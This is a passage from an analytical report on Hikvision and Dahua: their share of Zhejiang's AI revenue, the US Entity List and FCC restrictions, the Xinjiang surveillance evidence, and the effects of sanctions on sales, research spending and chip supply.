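Dahua's revenue in the same period was 22.9 billion yuan, according to FilingReader Intelligence's *Dahua Technology reports robust Q3 performance, announces dividend* (2025). With Dahua included, the share becomes:

(65.8 + 22.9) / 494.4 = 17.9 percent

The real share is probably much smaller. Both companies sell many products that contain no AI, and some of their sales belong to subsidiaries abroad or in other provinces. Hikvision's car-electronics and storage subsidiaries, for example, are Shijiazhuang and Wuhan companies, and these businesses had combined revenue of 7.7 billion yuan in 2025.

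Hikvision's original business inside China is also a shrinking part of the company. In 2024 overseas sales and newer businesses together overtook it for the first time, according to Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), and in 2025 the original business brought in only 43 percent of revenue. If Zhejiang counted only that business, and the proportion was the same in the first nine months, Hikvision's share would fall from 13.3 to 5.7 percent. This figure is an illustration, not a better estimate, because some of the newer products, such as industrial robots, may well belong in an AI total and some of the older ones may not.

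Chinese industry statistics count companies individually, so the provincial total could include sales by Hikvision's manufacturing subsidiary to other parts of the group. Hikvision's accounts exclude such sales. The 17.9 percent figure is therefore an upper limit only on the contribution from the two companies' sales to outside customers.

Hikvision and Dahua contributed much less to the growth of Zhejiang's AI industry than they may have contributed to its size. The province's AI revenue for the nine months was about 89 billion yuan higher than a year earlier, while the two companies' combined revenue rose by less than 0.6 billion yuan in all of 2025. Their contribution to growth could be larger than these figures suggest if the province counts only their AI products and sales of those products replaced sales of older equipment.

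Hikvision and Dahua could account for a larger share of core AI revenue in Hangzhou than in the province as a whole. The city aimed for core AI revenue of more than 390 billion yuan in 2025, and the two companies' full revenue that year equaled 32 percent of that target. The reasons for treating the provincial share as an upper limit also apply to this figure.

Zhejiang's share of Chinese AI cannot be calculated by dividing its reported AI revenue by the national figure, which almost certainly uses a narrower definition of the industry. The Star, citing official data, reports that China's AI industry had an output of 570 billion yuan in 2024. Zhejiang's reported growth rate implies that the province already had AI revenue of about 405 billion yuan in the first nine months of that year, or 71 percent of the national total for the full year. That share is too high to be believable, because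 Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong also have large AI industries.

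## What the US sanctions record shows

American officials have acted against Hikvision and Dahua by name, whereas China's tax refunds and most of its research grants are open to any company that qualifies. The best-known US measure, the Entity List rule of 9 October 2019, concerns repression in Xinjiang, but nearly all the others concern US national security.

### The Entity List rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese bodies to the list. Twenty are police bodies in Xinjiang, in the far north-west of China: the regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus under it and a police college. The other eight are companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek (known for speech recognition) and the face recognition companies Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu.

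A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury departments makes these decisions. It linked all 28 bodies to abuses in China's "campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It found that the police were "engaging in" activities contrary to American foreign policy interests and that the companies were "enabling" such activities. It did not accuse the companies of spying on Americans or selling insecure cameras.

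To list a company, the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is involved in such activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee published none of the facts it relied on to list Hikvision and Dahua, so the rule does not show which contracts or products led to the listings. The committee adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

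An exporter now needs a licence to send either company anything subject to the US export regulations. The regulations cover goods, software and technology in the United States, American products anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. A distributor in Singapore therefore needs a licence to resell an American processor to Dahua. A seller also needs one if its goods only pass through Dahua on their way to another customer. A chip made in Asia with little American technology may not need a licence.

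Officials review applications case by case for a short list of items, mostly protective gear and equipment that detects explosives or chemical, biological and radiation hazards. For everything else, including processors and design software, they apply a presumption of denial.

The rule restricts sales to the two companies, not purchases from them. American shops could still import Hikvision cameras after the rule took effect, and any later limits on those imports came from other laws.

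A listing has also generally applied only to the company it names, not automatically to its legally separate subsidiaries. In 2023 the Commerce Department added five of Hikvision's Xinjiang subsidiaries by name. In September 2025 it issued a much broader "affiliates rule", which extends the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. This would matter a great deal for Hikvision, which has many subsidiaries.

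However, the affiliates rule is not in force, because the department suspended it for a year in November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presents the extension as part of the US-China trade truce. The rule's future may therefore depend more on trade talks than on anything Hikvision or Dahua does.

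### The evidence from Xinjiang

The committee did not publish its evidence, but journalists and researchers have published much of their own. The contracts are the clearest evidence. By 2018 Hikvision and Dahua had won about $1.2 billion of business in 11 large surveillance projects in Xinjiang. Tender documents for one Hikvision project, in Karakax county, called for face recognition cameras at nearly a thousand mosques. Such documents show what a company agreed to supply and to whom, but not how officers later used each camera.

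A hacker took the Xinjiang Police Files from police computers in two of the region's counties, and the researcher Adrian Zenz and a group of news organisations published them in May 2022. The files include photographs of thousands of people whom the police had registered or detained, and orders to shoot detainees who tried to escape. They are much stronger evidence about the police than about what their suppliers, Hikvision and Dahua, knew.

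In 2020 and 2021 IPVM, an American research company that tests surveillance equipment, found Dahua code and documents that treated Uyghurs as a category for face recognition and described alerts to police when a camera identified a Uyghur person. This evidence bears more directly on Dahua than evidence of where its cameras are used, because a manufacturer may not know where its distributors' cameras end up, but someone has to add an ethnicity label deliberately.

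Dahua denied that it had developed technology to target any ethnic group. Hikvision objected to the listing and hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review its conduct. The company later reported that he had concluded it did not knowingly or intentionally commit abuses in five Xinjiang projects. This does not really rebut the committee's finding that the companies enabled abuses, which did not require proof of intent. China's foreign ministry denied that Xinjiang had any human rights problems and called the listings interference in the country's internal affairs.

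Dahua reportedly left the region in 2024, and Hikvision reportedly ended contracts held by five local subsidiaries late that year. Even after a company leaves, it stays listed unless the committee votes unanimously to remove it.

### Measures based on national security

The other American measures mostly limit what Americans may buy, import or invest in.

| Measure | Start | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
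| Federal purchasing ban | August 2019 | Purchases by US agencies; from August 2020 also contracts with companies that use the equipment |
| Investment ban | Ordered in November 2020 | American investment in Hikvision, but not in Dahua |
| Covered List ban on new models | November 2022 | Approval of new models for the US market |
| Extension to older models | July 2026 | Import and marketing of models approved earlier, for certain uses |
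| Component rules | October 2026 | Approval of other makers' devices that contain certain parts from listed companies |

The purchasing ban comes from section 889 of the defence budget law that Congress passed in 2018. The investment ban began as a presidential order against companies that the Defense Department had linked to China's military. A revised order in 2021 added surveillance technology used for repression as a reason for the ban, which now rests partly on the same human rights grounds as the Entity List rule.

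The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took the last three measures. It must approve most electronic devices that emit radio waves before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. Its Covered List consists of equipment that Congress or a security agency has judged an unacceptable risk. Hikvision and Dahua have been on it since March 2021, on the basis of section 889.

For Huawei, the list covers all telecommunications and video equipment. For Hikvision and Dahua, it covers equipment only when buyers use it for public safety, security of government buildings, surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. Under that wording, the two companies could still get approval for a new doorbell camera.

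The FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) shows that a restriction on certain uses of Hikvision and Dahua equipment had in practice become a ban on nearly all their new models. Since 2022, each company has needed an approved plan for keeping its products out of the forbidden uses before the FCC will authorize new models. By June 2026 the FCC had not approved any plan, because the meaning of "critical infrastructure" was still in dispute.

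The two companies' American subsidiaries challenged the FCC's order in court, and in 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of it. According to Justia's summary of *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. FCC* (2024), the court ruled that the companies could not contest their place on the Covered List because Congress had ratified the list's contents in a 2021 law. But the court struck down the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure, which covered anything "connected to" 16 broad sectors of the economy. The judges found it implausible that every system connected to food and agriculture, for example, was critical to national security.

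The FCC adopted a narrower definition of critical infrastructure in July 2026. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) defines it as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy or public health. The guidance still refers to the 16 sectors, but a system must also help provide one of 55 functions that the Department of Homeland Security considers critical. The FCC rejected Hikvision's proposal for a closed list of ten kinds of systems and assets, partly because it left out systems in health care, communications and food production.

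Older models remained on sale throughout this period. In June 2026 the FCC banned their import and marketing, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import ban expanded by FCC* gives 16 July as the effective date. For Hikvision and Dahua, the ban applies only to the uses on the Covered List. Importers may still bring in an older camera for a private house, and existing owners may keep using theirs. The FCC also suspended the part of the ban on critical infrastructure until its new definition of that term takes effect.

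Hikvision told the South China Morning Post that the decision was politically motivated, lacked a basis in law and was "not based on technical evidence or findings" (Deng, 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*). It has a point about the evidence, because the FCC did not present new tests of the cameras. The agency relied mainly on the judgment Congress had made in 2018 and on the argument that the older models are often functionally identical to the newer, banned ones. However, the FCC wrote that nobody who commented on the proposal had disputed the security concerns.

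It is up to the courts to decide whether the FCC may restrict products it has already approved. Hikvision sued over that power in December 2025, and the same appeals court had heard the case by October 2026. The judges "did not seem persuaded" by the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

Under its component rules, the FCC treats a device that contains a processor or similar part from a company on the Covered List as though that company had made the whole device. The rules took effect on 13 October 2026. Smalley (2026) reported in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* that the FCC first used them nine days later, to block a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter that contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The same rules could stop another camera brand from building new products around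 parts from Hikvision or Dahua.

In its *Notice of violation* (2026), the FCC objected to the test reports for ten Hikvision products, including a face recognition terminal and several door stations. Most of the reports showed electrical interference above the legal limit. The action was unrelated to security or Xinjiang.

Other countries have also acted. In June 2025 Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business after a national security review. India requires makers of internet-connected cameras to submit hardware and source code for laboratory testing. By 2026 this requirement had become a serious obstacle for Chinese brands.

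### What happened to sales

The effect is easiest to see in the American market. Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) reported on 2 December that Hikvision had confirmed it would stop supplying surveillance cameras to the United States. The trade magazine attributed the decision to FCC restrictions and federal purchasing bans, and added that the company was not necessarily leaving the American security market altogether. The Entity List rule can have contributed only indirectly, because it never prohibited selling cameras to Americans.

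Some of the cost falls on American dealers. Russell Electric & Security Services told the FCC that Hikvision products accounted for all of its annual revenue. All Around Distributors had $200,000 worth of Hikvision inventory and earned a fifth of its revenue from the brand.

The companies' worldwide results are harder to connect with the sanctions.

| Billion yuan | Hikvision revenue | Hikvision net profit | Dahua revenue |
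|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 41.9 | 9.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 | 49.8 | 11.4 | 23.7 |
| 2019 | 57.7 | 12.4 | 26.2 |
| 2020 | 63.5 | 13.4 | 26.5 |
| 2021 | 81.4 | 16.8 | 32.8 |
| 2022 | 83.2 | 12.8 | 30.6 |
| 2023 | 89.3 | 14.1 | 32.2 |
| 2024 | 92.5 | 12.0 | 32.2 |
| 2025 | 92.5 | 14.2 | 32.7 |

Hikvision's revenue grew by about 19 percent a year between 2019 and 2021, slightly faster than the 17 percent of the two years before, which suggests that the Entity List rule did not do the company great damage at once. Dahua's growth slowed over the same period, from about 18 to 12 percent a year. Both companies did worse in 2022, when Dahua's revenue fell by 7 percent and Hikvision's annual profit fell for the first time since it listed on the stock exchange.

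The companies also faced long Covid lockdowns in Chinese cities that year, and indebted local governments ran short of money. The FCC did not adopt its ban on new models until November, too late to explain much of the bad year. The Entity List rule could still have contributed after a delay, for example once the companies had used up their stockpiled parts.

Hikvision's revenue and profit recovered in 2026 while the FCC was tightening its rules, which also doesn't fit a simple decline under sanctions. Its third-quarter report, *2026年三季度报告* (2026), shows revenue of 74.0 billion yuan for the first nine months, up 12.6 percent on a year earlier, and net profit up 38.6 percent. Hikvision had reported particularly strong growth in emerging markets in 2025, so sales there may have made up for some of the business it lost elsewhere.

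### Research spending and chips

Hikvision's research spending rose from 7.6 percent of revenue in 2017 to 12.7 percent in 2025, and the amount spent more than tripled. The share had already reached 9 percent in 2018, a year before the listing. The sanctions may have contributed to the increase, because a company that loses access to American components needs engineers to redesign its products around others. Hikvision was also developing large AI models and expanding into robots and car electronics, and the tax system subsidized research. The accounts do not separate the cost of replacing American parts from other research spending.

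Stockpiles are a more direct sign of concern about supply. In May 2019, American newspapers reported that the government was considering a listing, and Hikvision's inventories roughly doubled that year to about 11 billion yuan. The company had good reason to buy chips while it still could. But stockpiling can have other causes. In the first nine months of 2026, Hikvision's cash flow from operations fell by 47 percent to 7.2 billion yuan, mainly because it was again buying stock in advance. Yicai's *壹评级：经营杠杆释放红利，海康威视盈利加速修复* (2026), an assessment by a Chinese financial news outlet, attributes the latest build-up to rising prices for electronic components.

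Other American rules affected the supply of chips. In 2020 the United States cut off HiSilicon, then a leading supplier of processors for Chinese cameras, from the foreign factories that made its chips. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to all of China. Even without the Entity List rule, Hikvision and Dahua would have had to find new chip suppliers for some of their products.

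### Why the revenue figures cannot settle the question

To measure what the listing did, one would need to know how the companies would have fared without it. Economists usually estimate this by comparing listed companies with similar unlisted ones:

effect = (L₁ − L₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

L is the average growth rate of the listed companies and U is that of the unlisted ones, with 0 for the years before the listing and 1 for the years after. If growth fell from 18 to 8 percent a year at listed companies and from 15 to 9 percent at unlisted ones, the estimated effect of the listing would be a loss of 4 percentage points a year. The other 6 points of the listed companies' decline would be attributed to the industry's slowdown.

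Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used comparisons of this kind and found that American suppliers lost market value and profits after the United States restricted exports to their Chinese customers. The suppliers' losses could be large even if those customers quickly found other suppliers.

It is hard to find a good comparison for Hikvision and Dahua, because no unlisted camera maker is of similar size. The most obvious choice is Uniview, a smaller competitor also based in Hangzhou, which the Commerce Department did not list until December 2024. Uniview sold to many of the same kinds of customers and faced the same lockdowns and unpaid bills. But it could also have gained business from buyers who were wary of its listed rivals, and the comparison would then exaggerate the harm the listing did to them.
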